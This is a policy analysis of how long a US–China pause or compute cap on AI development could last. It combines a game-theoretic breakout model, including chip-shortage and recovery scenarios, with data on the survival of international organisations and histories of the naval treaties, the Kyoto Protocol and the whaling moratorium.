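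In the model, a country can be deterred from breaking out even when a breakout would probably succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent the whole gain from cooperation on inspections at the start, it would succeed about 51 per cent of the time (e^(−0.0556 × 12)). Those odds might be enough to discourage a government that calculates as the model assumes, but they would do little to reassure the other country.

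*AI breakout time*, a forum post from September 2026, proposes first choosing a safe minimum for the time needed to reach dangerous AI capabilities, then setting limits that produce it. It follows the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, the post recommends two to three years, partly because when the estimate is three years, the true figure might be one. The comparison with Gan is loose, because Gan's window is the time needed to overtake a rival, but a window that starts at 12 months and then shrinks is well short of two to three years.

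### What moves the date

The 18.9-month date is very sensitive to the assumptions. The table shows the results when Gan changes one assumption at a time, except that the cases with equal capability also give the two countries equal compute.

| Change from the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| The other side needs 2 months to restart | 10.9 |
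| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's early progress | 2.5 |
| The follower has equal compute and no diffusion, but is still 6 months behind | never |
| The leader would win 60% of control in a race | 2.9 |
| Equal capability, with a 12-month lead decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal capability, with a 6-month lead decisive | never |

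At half the monitoring cost, the model stops at month 31.8 because a later breakout could not overtake the leader before the leader restarts at month 36, when Gan's pause is due to end.

More equal rivals generally have less time. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and it benefits more from each new chip. If the leader would end up with most of the control after a race, the follower gains less from the pause and has more reason to cheat.

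In the equal cases, both countries pause at the same level, so any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once. Gan therefore measures the window instead as the time the cheater needs to build a decisive lead. In the 12-month case, a lead is decisive if it equals the progress an open, full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months after the pause began.

### A shortage followed by recovery

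Gan does not consider a chip shortage, but a few lines of arithmetic extend the formula for equal rivals to cover one. The shortage results below are not in the paper, but they use its payoffs, monitoring cost and threshold for a decisive lead.

If research speed at the start is 1 and doubles every 12 months, a full-speed programme covers a distance of

12/ln 2 × (2 − 1) = 17.3

in its first 12 months. One unit is a month of work at the starting speed. A breakout that begins after d months of compute growth starts at a speed of 2^(d/12), so it covers that distance in

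w = (12/ln 2) × ln(1 + 2^(−d/12)) months.

At d = 0 this gives 12 months, and at d = 12.4 it gives the critical 6.89.

Now suppose the countries sign during a disruption in which the installed base stops growing. While supply stays flat, research speed stays at 1, so a breakout needs the full 17.3 months and the window stays at that length. Under these assumptions, the pause could last indefinitely. Once growth resumes, the formula applies with d counted from the recovery. The window falls to 12 months at that point, and cooperation ends about 12.4 months later.

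Faster growth shortens both periods. If research speed doubles every h months after the recovery, the window becomes

w = (h/ln 2) × ln(1 + (12/h) × 2^(−d/h)).

If compute doubles every three months, research speed doubles every six, so h = 6. The window is then (6/ln 2) × ln 3 = 9.5 months when growth resumes. Cooperation ends when w = 6.89, which gives

d = (6/ln 2) × ln(2/(2^(6.89/6) − 1)) = 4.3 months.

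A breakout that starts shortly before the recovery also uses the chips that arrive while it is under way. If the cheater knows when supply will recover, the window therefore starts to shrink up to 17.3 months before any new chips arrive.

| Start of the breakout | Window if compute then doubles every 6 months | Window if it doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| Long before the recovery | 17.3 | 17.3 |
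| 12 months before | 16.6 | 16.1 |
| 6 months before | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| When growth resumes | 12.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 months after | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| 12 months after | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Doubling the monitoring cost raises the critical window to 13.8 months, so in normal times equal rivals with a 12-month window could not agree to a pause. With compute flat, their window lengthens to 17.3 months, so they could. If both knew when growth would resume at the six-month doubling rate, the agreement would fail about four months before the recovery began. A shortage can therefore make a pause possible even when that pause would not survive the recovery.

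The date cooperation ends depends on how many chips arrive as well as how quickly. Cooperation ends when compute has grown about 4.2-fold at the slower rate and 2.7-fold at the faster one. If supply jumped once and then stayed flat, the countries could tolerate an increase of about 6.3-fold, because the window would be 17.3/√6.3 = 6.89 months. Capping the installed base at four times its shortage level would keep the window at about 8.7 months for as long as both sides respected the cap. The pause on research would then depend on a second limit, on hardware, which would start to constrain them during the recovery.

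In Gan's model, unequal countries have somewhat less time than equal rivals during the shortage but more after it. With the paper's parameters and flat compute, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up. That time would fall to 12 months when growth resumed and reach the critical window 18.9 months later. The equal case is probably less realistic today. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has only 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. One site is a poor measure of a country's total, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat China and the United States as equals.

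### Growth that is neither flat nor constant

The 17.3 months apply only to a disruption severe enough to stop growth. In a demand-driven shortage like the one in 2026, the installed base keeps growing, so the window starts to shrink as soon as the countries sign. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, or doubled about every 7.6 months. If that rate continued, cooperation would end after about 16.6 months under the equal-rivals formula. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the new computing power sold each quarter was doubling every nine months by October 2026. If the stock grew at that rate, the pause could last about 20.4 months.

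Both rates are slower than the six-month doubling in Gan's main example. Growth has also been uneven. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Growth after a disruption could be even more uneven. Fabs reopening after a blockade might rush to fill a backlog of orders and then slow down, in which case much of the damage to the window would come early.

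The length of cooperation also depends on how much extra compute speeds up research. Forethought uses an estimate that ten times the compute makes research five times as fast. Under that assumption, cooperation between equal rivals ends 7.8 months after a recovery in which compute doubles every six months, instead of 12.4 months. This small change matters about as much as a large difference in the speed of the recovery.

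### A threat that can become too dangerous

Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the risks in the game are also illustrative. If a race carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 40, R would fall to 0.7, and equal rivals could cooperate for 19.2 months after growth resumed. At 60 per cent, R would be 0.4, below the 0.6 a country gets by waiting. A country that discovered a breakout would then do better to stay paused, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the other side.

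In the repeated game, fear of a race made almost any government keep the limit. Here the same fear can make a breakout safer for the cheater, because the other side would not dare to respond. Gan finds this problem when using the risks the model calculates from the AI Futures Project's figures: 80 per cent for a race and 2.3 per cent for a 36-month pause. The leader's threat to respond becomes credible only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less deadly, and cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe in an unpaced development programme is 25 per cent rather than the project's 75, the threat is credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little that cooperation ends after about three days.

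It's also unclear whether being overtaken during a pause would be decisive. In Gan's main example, a follower that breaks out on the first day overtakes the leader. But if the leader waits the full 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6, because the follower's own research is much slower. The threat is serious only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, perhaps for a cyberattack or military pressure. Otherwise, the follower gains little from this breakout, and the 18.9-month limit does not apply.

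### Ways the pause could last longer

Monitoring may be much cheaper than Gan assumes. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring costs each country 0.86, or 57 per cent of its gain from cooperation. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a forum summary of Plan A, the initial verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's units can't be converted to dollars, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with inspections that consume more than half the value of avoiding a race. But Gan leaves out the security risk of inspections, which might expose secrets that governments value highly.

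If monitoring cost half as much, equal rivals could cooperate for about 26 months after a recovery in which computing power doubled every six months, but for only about 12 months if it doubled every three.

Safety research could also extend the pause. In the main example, the follower's safety knowledge grows half as fast as the leader's. Gan considers an agreement that requires both countries to do the same, verified amount of safety research. In a 36-month pause, this lowers the simulated chance of catastrophe from 2.3 to 1.6 per cent, a cut of 32 per cent. The same cut would lower the game's chance of catastrophe from 10 to 6.8 per cent and raise C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cooperation then becomes more attractive and a breakout less tempting, so the critical window falls to 5.44 months and the last possible date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5.

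This benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the monitoring cost by more than 27 per cent. It would probably also be smaller between countries that already did similar amounts of safety research. The follower would catch up just as quickly, since safety research changes what the countries gain from the pause but not how many chips they have.

Gan examines decisions at each review date separately, without repeated renewals or renegotiation, so the model leaves out how valuing future cooperation can discourage cheating. This probably makes the dates too early. Gan's assumptions that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that a discovery is always public could make them too late. The model also has compute growing at a fixed rate, but governments that doubted the agreement would have reason to buy more chips.

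Even before the cut-off date, a race is always another possible equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too, however cheap the monitoring is. Gan therefore describes the dates as boundaries that hold for particular inputs, not as estimates of how long a treaty would last. An agreement could collapse in its first month because one government lost confidence in the other, even though the response window was still a year or more.

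## Statistics on how long treaties and international organisations last

Political scientists have counted how often governments leave international organisations, the standing bodies that administer many treaties. Their counts give a rough base rate for a compute agreement, which models of when a government would gain by leaving can't provide. However, the counts don't measure how burdensome the rules were for each member.

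### How often organisations end

*Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) has the longest record, covering 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39 per cent) had ended.

Some of these endings were mostly a change of name or management. Successors replaced 61 of the organisations, and another 40 merged with or joined other bodies. Members dissolved 58 and let 48 fall into disuse, and only 4 reached an expiry date set in their founding treaty. These last three groups, 110 of the 561 organisations (20 per cent), ended without a formal replacement. Most founding treaties set no end date, so the record provides very little evidence about agreements that have one.

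The organisations that ended had lasted 23 years on average, but that figure leaves out those still running, so it does not show how long a new organisation can be expected to last. The share that ended in their first decade is more useful here. Every organisation in the sample was founded at least ten years before 2015, and 47 of them, about 8 per cent, ended within ten years. If a compute agreement were typical, it would have roughly a 92 per cent chance of lasting ten years, which is long enough to outlast a disruption of two to five years and continue well into the recovery.

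But the risk varies greatly over time. About 29 per cent of existing organisations ended in the 1940s, 5 per cent in the 1980s and 18 per cent in the 1990s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni links the peaks to the world wars, the Great Depression and the end of the Cold War. *What Kills International Organizations?*, a follow-up with data to 2016, also finds that external shocks are a leading reason organisations end. New fabs are a much smaller shock than a world war, but a war over Taiwan could cause a chip shortage and also create the conditions in which organisations most often collapse. An agreement signed after such a war might have better prospects, since governments founded many new organisations after both world wars.

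### Technical bodies and security bodies

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni used a proportional hazards model, which estimates how each feature of an organisation changes its risk of ending at any given time, holding the other features constant. The risk was about 40 per cent lower for technical and scientific organisations than for economic ones. For security organisations, which include disarmament bodies, it was about 79 per cent higher than for economic ones in the version of the model that treats mergers and successions as survival. In the other version, the difference could not be distinguished from chance.

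Of the 19 technical organisations that existed in 1914, only 2 ended during the First World War or the decade after it, compared with 6 of the 10 economic organisations and both of the security ones. The long-lived technical bodies did unthreatening work that was useful to everyone, such as standardising postal rates and units of measurement. Inspectors in a compute agreement would also do technical work, such as counting chips, but the limit on compute would be about security. These results therefore suggest a higher risk than the 8 per cent average.

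Larger organisations also lasted longer. Each additional member was associated with about a 3 per cent lower risk of ending, although this may partly be because successful organisations attract members and failing ones lose them. The evidence on restricted membership is mixed. Organisations open to all states survived better in the simple comparison, but restricted membership was associated with lower risk in the regression, which controlled for size, region and purpose.

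An agreement between only the United States and China would not appear in this data, because an organisation needs at least three members to be counted. Such an agreement would end if either party left, whereas a body with dozens of members can continue after one leaves.

The bodies in the sample most similar to a compute cap are the few that tried to manage quantities. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni lists several groups of exporting countries that coordinated production and trade: a coffee board (1940–48) and associations for copper (1968–97), bananas (1974–96), iron ore (1975–98) and tin (1983–2001). These five lasted 20 years on average, but they are examples of bodies that failed, so the average can't show how long such groups usually last.

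They were vulnerable, in her view, because each had a single narrow task and could not adapt to a shock such as falling demand for its commodity. This supports the idea that market changes can end a quantity agreement, but a chip boom is the opposite of falling demand. Exporters' groups exist to earn more from their product, so they have less to offer members when demand falls, whereas a compute cap would be easier to keep if demand for chips fell.

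Prominence may help an agreement last. *The Death of Major International Organizations* identifies only 21 major organisations that have ended since 1815 and finds that governments dissolve major ones at considerably lower rates than minor ones. A compute agreement between the leading powers would probably be prominent, even if it had few members.

### Meetings without results

An organisation can survive long after it stops achieving anything. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Gray (2018) studied 70 organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members, using data from 1948 to 2013. For each year, she compared the members' actual trade with what a standard economic model predicts from factors such as their size, distance apart and common languages.

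An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded at least as much as predicted. It was a "zombie" if it still operated but trade fell short, and dead if it showed no activity. Across the years, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead. So about two in five of the organisations still operating were falling short of their main purpose.

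This fits Keohane's expectation that an agreement's institutions will often outlast the limits it sets. A compute agreement would still appear in a list of surviving organisations even if its cap no longer restricted anyone.

The 38 per cent figure is only a rough guide to how often this happens. Trade depends on many things that a secretariat can't control, so an organisation could do useful work and still count as a zombie, or do nothing and count as alive because its members traded heavily anyway. A compute agreement would be easier to judge, because one could compare the cap with what each party was able to build.

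Gray found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their staff had real authority and their headquarters were in a city where people wanted to live. She measured each city's appeal by the hardship pay that the US State Department gives its staff there. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM, for example, struggled to recruit senior staff after conditions worsened in Georgetown, Guyana, where its secretariat is based.

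More ambitious organisations were more likely to be dead, as Downs and colleagues would predict for agreements that require more of their members. This result is weak, though, because it appears in only one of the three main versions of the model and is statistically significant there only at a lenient threshold.

In a 2026 policy brief, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record. For a compute agreement, this would show whether inspectors were making fewer visits, but not whether the parties had tripled the cap at a well-attended meeting.

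### Who leaves and what happens next

Governments threaten to leave international organisations far more often than they actually leave. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations, with no upward trend. It estimates that governments carried out only about 10 per cent of their threats to withdraw, and that about half of those that left later rejoined. The dataset comes mainly from news reports, so it may miss withdrawals that received little coverage.

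Their explanation is that governments mostly use withdrawal as a bargaining tool after quieter methods have failed. In 2018, Donald Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, got lower costs and then stayed. This counts as survival in the statistics, although the terms changed. Rising costs could therefore undermine limits even though the withdrawal rate is low. A party that wanted more chips after supply recovered might threaten to leave, get a higher cap and never appear in a list of withdrawals.

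Countries that leave tend to want different policies from the other members and are often losing power relative to them. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas reason that a declining country has its best chance to bargain now, while a rising one can wait until it is stronger. By that reasoning, if new fabs strengthened one party to a compute agreement, the other would be more likely to leave. The repeated game suggested the opposite, because the party with the new fabs gains most from a breakout. The withdrawal data can't show which party is more likely to leave, because they measure a country's overall power, not its ability to make chips.

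They also did not find that countries were more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement. One would expect such a link if strict rules mainly drove governments out. Other research is divided. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) cites one study by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild in which organisations with more authority lost more members, and another by Dijkstra and Ghassim that found no relationship. Authority is also a poor measure of the burden on members, because a powerful organisation may ask for things that its members want to do anyway.

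Most organisations survive a departure. The 2024 article covers 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, with an extension to 2020, and finds that withdrawals do not generally raise the risk that an organisation will end, although a founding member's exit does. The exit of an economically powerful member was associated with a better chance of survival, apparently because the remaining members reformed the organisation or cooperated more easily, or because the powerful state returned. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas treat the lack of a statistically clear effect as support for their view that ordinary withdrawals do little harm, but there could also be a real effect that is too small or irregular to detect in the data.

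The finding about powerful members is not very reassuring for a compute agreement. If the United States left, the remaining members could not solve the problem by cooperating better, because they would still face an American AI programme with no limits. Other members might also leave. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, although they stress that most withdrawals do not lead to others.

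It also matters less for a compute agreement that many countries rejoin organisations they have left. The United States left UNESCO in the 1980s and returned in 2003, and the organisation could resume the relationship roughly where it had stopped. A country that left a compute agreement for two years could return with a large lead in AI, which rejoining would not undo.

### Terms accepted in hard times

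A shortage could lead governments to accept terms they would refuse when chips were plentiful. Similarly, the political scientist Beth Simmons reported in 2014 that governments accepted stricter investment treaties during economic downturns. These treaties protect foreign investors, usually by letting them take a government to international arbitration. A weak economy makes a government more eager to attract investors, and the treaty still binds it after the economy recovers.

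An investment treaty may last partly because leaving it achieves so little. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite Peinhardt and Wellhausen (2016), who found that most of the legal protections remain after a state withdraws from an investment treaty, because so many of these treaties overlap. By contrast, a party that left a single compute agreement would be free of its limit at once, unless other agreements imposed it too.

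The 2024 article also cites research in which economic crises helped international organisations last longer. However, that research concerns crises during an organisation's life, whereas a compute agreement would begin during a shortage and then have to survive the recovery of supply.

### Oil contracts when prices rise

The closest measured parallel to a bargain whose terms become costly is oil nationalisation. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examined nationalisations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and found that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

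The reasoning is much the same as for a cartel in a boom. A government that seizes a foreign company's oil field loses the company's expertise and future investment, but its immediate gain is larger when the oil price is high.

According to a VoxEU column on oil-price risk, a contract can protect a country against low prices because the company keeps paying taxes on projects that might otherwise have lost money. In return, the company wants a share of the profits when prices are high, which is when the government is most tempted to take everything. A compute agreement signed in a shortage has a similar weakness if one party accepts it for its early benefits and has to give something up in return later.

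The pattern held when Guriev and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between countries, according to another VoxEU column they wrote about an earlier version of the study. They used this control to test whether the pattern arose simply because the countries with the weakest institutions nationalised the most, whatever the price.

This is the clearest statistical support for the view that rising costs end agreements, but it doesn't show that most contracts fail in a boom, because failure can become more likely and still be uncommon. The parties also differ from those in a compute agreement. An oil company can sue or refuse to invest again, but it can't retaliate by seizing an oil field, whereas a state that discovers a breakout can restart its own AI programme, which may deter the breakout or turn it into a race.

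Breaking an agreement becomes more tempting as the gain from doing so grows. For an oil contract, that gain grows when the oil price is high, but for a compute cap it grows when chips become plentiful and probably cheaper.

### Agreements that never enter the statistics

All these studies cover agreements that governments chose to make. Such agreements are probably easier to keep than the ones that governments refused, so their survival rates may not apply to a limit on a strategic technology.

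Suppose governments consider 100 possible agreements. Eighty would stay easy to keep, and 95 per cent of those would last ten years. The other 20 would become hard to keep, and only 30 per cent of those would last ten years. If governments can mostly predict which agreements will become hard to keep, they might sign all 80 of the easy ones and only 5 of the hard ones. On average, 77.5 of the 85 signed agreements, or 91 per cent, would last ten years. Applying that rate to another hard agreement would greatly overstate its chance of lasting, which is 30 per cent.

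The numbers are invented, but the 92 per cent ten-year survival rate in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data could come from the same kind of mixture. Most of the organisations in that sample never asked a great power to give up a technology it considered vital.

A shortage might make the problem worse by leading governments to sign more demanding agreements. If a limit requires almost no sacrifice in the first few years, governments may accept one they would otherwise have rejected, and agreements made during a shortage would then fail more often than ordinary ones. Governments that look further ahead would refuse to sign, or would sign only a weak limit. In that case, the agreements that were signed might last well, but mostly because they required little.

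Selection can also make the record look too bleak. Many organisations in these samples faded away because their members lost interest. Governments that believed an AI race could end in catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to keep an agreement going than the members of a banana exporters' association had.

Gray considers a related objection, that states may create organisations to fail and so give them weak powers and unattractive headquarters. She replies that governments would hardly rent a building and hire staff for a body they expected to achieve nothing. She also controls for how similarly the members vote at the United Nations and how much economic integration they planned. These controls make her results about staff and headquarters more credible, but they can't show how organisations that governments never founded would have fared.

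This problem affects the oil study less because it compares periods of high and low prices, and a government that signs a contract can't know what oil will cost ten years later. Some contracts therefore become costly in ways neither side expected. Governments can anticipate a recovery in chip supply, so a compute limit could fail well before an oil contract under similar pressure would.

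## Historical limits tested by rising costs in warships, emissions and whaling

Histories of individual limits sometimes show why a particular government decided that a limit had become too burdensome, which statistics on treaties can't do. Governments have agreed to limits on warships, greenhouse gases and whaling that placed very little burden on some of the parties at first, and important members later left all three agreements.

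| Limit | Who gave up little at first | Who gave up more | Who left or refused to renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Naval Treaty, 1930 | United States, which had not built all the ships it was entitled to | Japan, whose navy wanted a higher ratio | Japan |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Russia and Ukraine, whose emissions had collapsed | Canada and Japan | Canada left; Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused second targets |
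| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | Countries that had stopped whaling | Japan, Norway, Iceland and the Soviet Union | Iceland left from 1992 to 2002, and Japan left in 2019 |

### Warships from 1930 to 1938

In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships and pause building new ones. The London Naval Treaty of April 1930 extended the pause to the end of 1936. In that treaty, Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted limits on the total tonnage of their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan could have about 70 per cent of the American total in these classes, but only 60 per cent in heavy cruisers.

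The Depression had begun, and governments had little money for warships. The United States in particular was well below its limits, because Congress had not paid for all the ships the treaty allowed. Congress did not authorise the navy to build up to treaty strength until March 1934. Japan stayed much closer to its limits, and many of its naval officers never forgave the government for accepting a heavy cruiser limit of 60 per cent of the American one.

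The treaty had an escape clause for threats from outside. Under Article 21, in the text held by the National Library of New Zealand, any of the three powers could exceed its limits if it judged that new ships built by a country outside this part of the treaty had materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much it would add and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. France and Italy had refused to accept the limits on smaller ships, so the clause gave Britain a way to respond to them without ending the treaty. It did not help Japan, whose complaint was about the other two powers bound by the limits. The 1922 treaty, also held by the National Library of New Zealand, had a broader clause on changed circumstances, but it only allowed a power to ask for a conference.

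In talks in late 1934, Japan demanded the same upper limit for all three navies, and Britain and the United States refused. On 29 December, Japan gave the two years' notice needed to end the 1922 treaty on 31 December 1936. The 1930 tonnage limits expired the same day under their own terms, so Japan ended the whole system without breaking its rules.

There is a reasonable case that the limits on battleships failed because they became harder to sustain. A ban on new battleships is easy to keep while the old ones are in good condition, but Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, notes that the existing fleets were nearly 20 years old by 1935. Italy laid down two battleships in 1934, and France laid down one in 1935. Italy's ships fitted within its remaining allowance from 1922, but the French ship took France over its own. These three ships made it harder for the other powers to hold off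 building. Funding was also returning, and in 1933 the United States began paying for warships from a public works programme, partly to create jobs in idle shipyards. By the middle of the decade, according to the history site Navy General Board, the five treaty powers and Germany were all designing or building new battleships.

But spare shipyards do not explain the break, because the United States had the most capacity to build and yet stayed, signing another treaty in 1936. Japan had a much smaller industry and was likely to fall further behind in an open race than the ratios required. Its aims had changed, however, and a navy preparing to dominate East Asia was unwilling to accept a permanent American lead. Japan had occupied Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations, and officers who opposed the treaties had pushed aside those who supported them.

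I would put most of the weight on these political aims, though the American recovery probably affected the timing.

While Congress left part of the US allowance unused, Japan's fleet was larger relative to the American one than the treaty ratio. Suppose the United States had 80 of the 100 ships it was allowed and Japan had all of its 70. Japan's fleet would be 87.5 per cent of the American one, but would fall to 70 per cent once the United States filled its quota. Similarly, under a compute agreement with unequal caps, a shortage that kept the leader well below its cap could leave the follower closer to parity than under the agreed caps. The follower would lose that advantage when supply recovered.

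In March 1936, Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty to replace earlier naval treaties that were due to expire, apart from the 1930 rules on submarine warfare, which had no end date (preamble, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, NavWeaps). The new treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage but kept limits on the size and type of each ship. Article 6 barred new heavy cruisers until 1943, although a party could build them if other countries' construction threatened its security (treaty text, National Library of New Zealand).

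The new treaty kept the old limit of 35,000 tons for a battleship. Japan refused to join or to say what it was building, and in November 1937 it secretly laid down the *Yamato*, of about 64,000 tons. In June 1938 the three signatories raised their limit to 45,000 tons. The treaty had no provision for an automatic increase, and Navy General Board describes some complicated diplomacy before the change. Military Wiki, a volunteer-written site, dates the treaty's effective end to the outbreak of war in September 1939. The signatories therefore still had a limit in the treaty's last year, but they had raised it by 29 per cent because of Japan.

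### Emissions under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012, mostly relative to 1990 levels. Each country received allowances equal to its limit and could sell the ones it didn't need. Russia only had to keep its emissions at or below their 1990 level. Its economy had collapsed with the Soviet Union, and its emissions in 2010 were still about a third below that level.

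Russia therefore had good reason to be comfortable with the limit, but it refused another one. On 8 December 2010 it told the UN climate secretariat that it did not intend to take a target for the second period, according to UNFCCC's *Doha amendment to the Kyoto Protocol*. Japan sent a similar message two days later. New Zealand stayed in the Protocol but chose to set its next target under the broader climate convention.

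Rising costs don't explain Russia's decision very well. It was offering to cut emissions to 15 to 25 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020, and even a 25 per cent cut would have left its limit well above its actual emissions. Russia objected mainly that the Protocol placed no limits on the United States, which had never ratified it, or on China. A loose limit is easy to keep, but a government may also lose little by dropping it. Russia's surplus allowances were worth money only if somebody wanted to buy them, and by 2010 there were far more sellers than buyers.

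A majority of parties feared that countries could use surplus allowances from earlier years to avoid cutting emissions at all, according to the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries. *Doha on AAUs*, by the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, put the surplus from the first period at 13 billion allowances, each worth one tonne of carbon dioxide. At the Doha conference in December 2012, governments restricted their use and adopted a rule to prevent a new surplus.

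The new rule cancelled any of a country's allowances for 2013–20 that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–10. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1990 and an average of 60 a year in 2008–10. A second target of 80 a year would give it 640 allowances over eight years. The rule would cancel 160 of them, leaving 480 (8 × 60). The country could keep emitting 60 a year, but it would need allowances from elsewhere to cover any increase.

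Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all contested the rule, Carbon Market Watch reported. It was a problem for Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine because they had expected to increase their emissions as their economies grew, according to Climate Home News' *Belarus threaten to leave Kyoto Protocol after Doha controversy*. Kazakhstan, which had not had a target in the first period, asked which emissions counted, according to UNFCCC's *Request from Kazakhstan for clarification of the text of Article 3* (2013). A later draft decision, UNFCCC's *Clarification of the text in section G*, applied the rule to countries without a first-period target.

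These countries treated the slack as part of the bargain. The limit became a burden even without a rise in their emissions, because the other parties removed the room for growth. Members of a compute agreement might meet the same resistance if they tried to lower a loose cap to the number of chips each party held. A country still building its first large data centres would have particular reason to object. Russia's refusal, however, came two years before the Doha rule, so the rule can't have caused it.

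Canada fits the rising-cost explanation better. It promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, or roughly 560 million tonnes a year. Canada did not have to act immediately, because the first period was more than ten years away, but its limit was never slack in the way Russia's was. Its emissions were already above the 1990 level in 1997 and kept growing with its oil industry. By 2010 they were about 690 million tonnes, some 17 per cent above 1990.

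Canada gave notice on 15 December 2011 and left a year later, 16 days before the first period ended. If it had stayed, it would have had to buy enough allowances to cover its excess emissions or carry the shortfall into the second period with a 30 per cent penalty. The environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of compliance at about 14 billion Canadian dollars. If the excess was around 140 million tonnes a year, or 700 million over five years, that works out to about 20 dollars a tonne.

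Rising emissions had made the target expensive, but even here cost is only part of the explanation. The surplus elsewhere was more than 18 times Canada's shortfall, so Canada could have complied without closing a single oil field if it had been willing to send the money abroad. A change of government also made leaving politically easy. The Conservatives, who took office in 2006, had inherited the target from the Liberals and had never intended to meet it. Like Russia, they complained that the United States and China had no limits. The American refusal was especially awkward because Canada sells much of its oil to the United States and competes with American firms.

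The Protocol survived, and the European Union and several other parties took second targets. But the Doha Amendment, which set those targets, needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties and entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. For eight years, countries that chose to meet their second targets did so without a legal obligation, while the largest emitters were either outside the limits or had never had any.

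### The whaling moratorium

Whalers killed about 2.9 million whales in the twentieth century, including nearly 70,000 a year in the 1960s, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024). Many stocks collapsed, and so did much of the industry. Britain, the Netherlands and Australia had all given up commercial whaling by the end of the 1970s. So when the International Whaling Commission (IWC) voted 25 to 7 for a moratorium in 1982, many of the governments in favour had no whaling industry to restrict.

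The moratorium on commercial whaling is one paragraph in the rules attached to the 1946 whaling convention. It set catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season and required the International Whaling Commission (IWC) to assess the effects and consider other limits by 1990 (IWC, *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule*, 2018). The IWC set no other limits, and the zero limits remain in place because the paragraph has no expiry date.

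A government needs three-quarters of the votes cast for and against to change the number. The *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (Centre for International Law, 1946) also lets any government escape a new rule by objecting within an initial period of 90 days, which can be extended, and the rule then applies only to governments that have not objected. A government can leave the convention on 30 June of any year if it gives notice by 1 January, and it can issue its own permits to kill whales for scientific research at any time.

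Countries used all of these exits. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium. Peru soon withdrew its objection, and Japan followed in 1987 and 1988 after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. Japan then continued to hunt under research permits. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. In *Resolution 1998-1* (1998), the International Whaling Commission complained that Norway had raised its quota again despite three earlier calls to stop, but it had no power to enforce those calls.

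Iceland had not objected in time, so the moratorium applied to it until it left the convention in June 1992. It rejoined in October 2002 with a reservation that exempted it from the zero catch limits but promised no commercial whaling before 2006. Eighteen governments objected to the reservation, but Iceland resumed commercial whaling in 2006. By leaving and rejoining, it had gained an exemption that it failed to secure in the 1980s.

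Meanwhile, some whale populations recovered. About 50,000 humpbacks were migrating to their Antarctic feeding grounds in September 2026, according to The Queenslander's *‘Not all good news’ amid whale conservation anniversary* (2026). Dnews' *Η Ισλανδία βάζει τέλος στη φαλαινοθηρία* reported that fin whales are still vulnerable worldwide but of least concern in the North Atlantic, where Iceland hunts them. The ban on hunting scarce whales had therefore come to forbid some hunting that the stocks could probably sustain.

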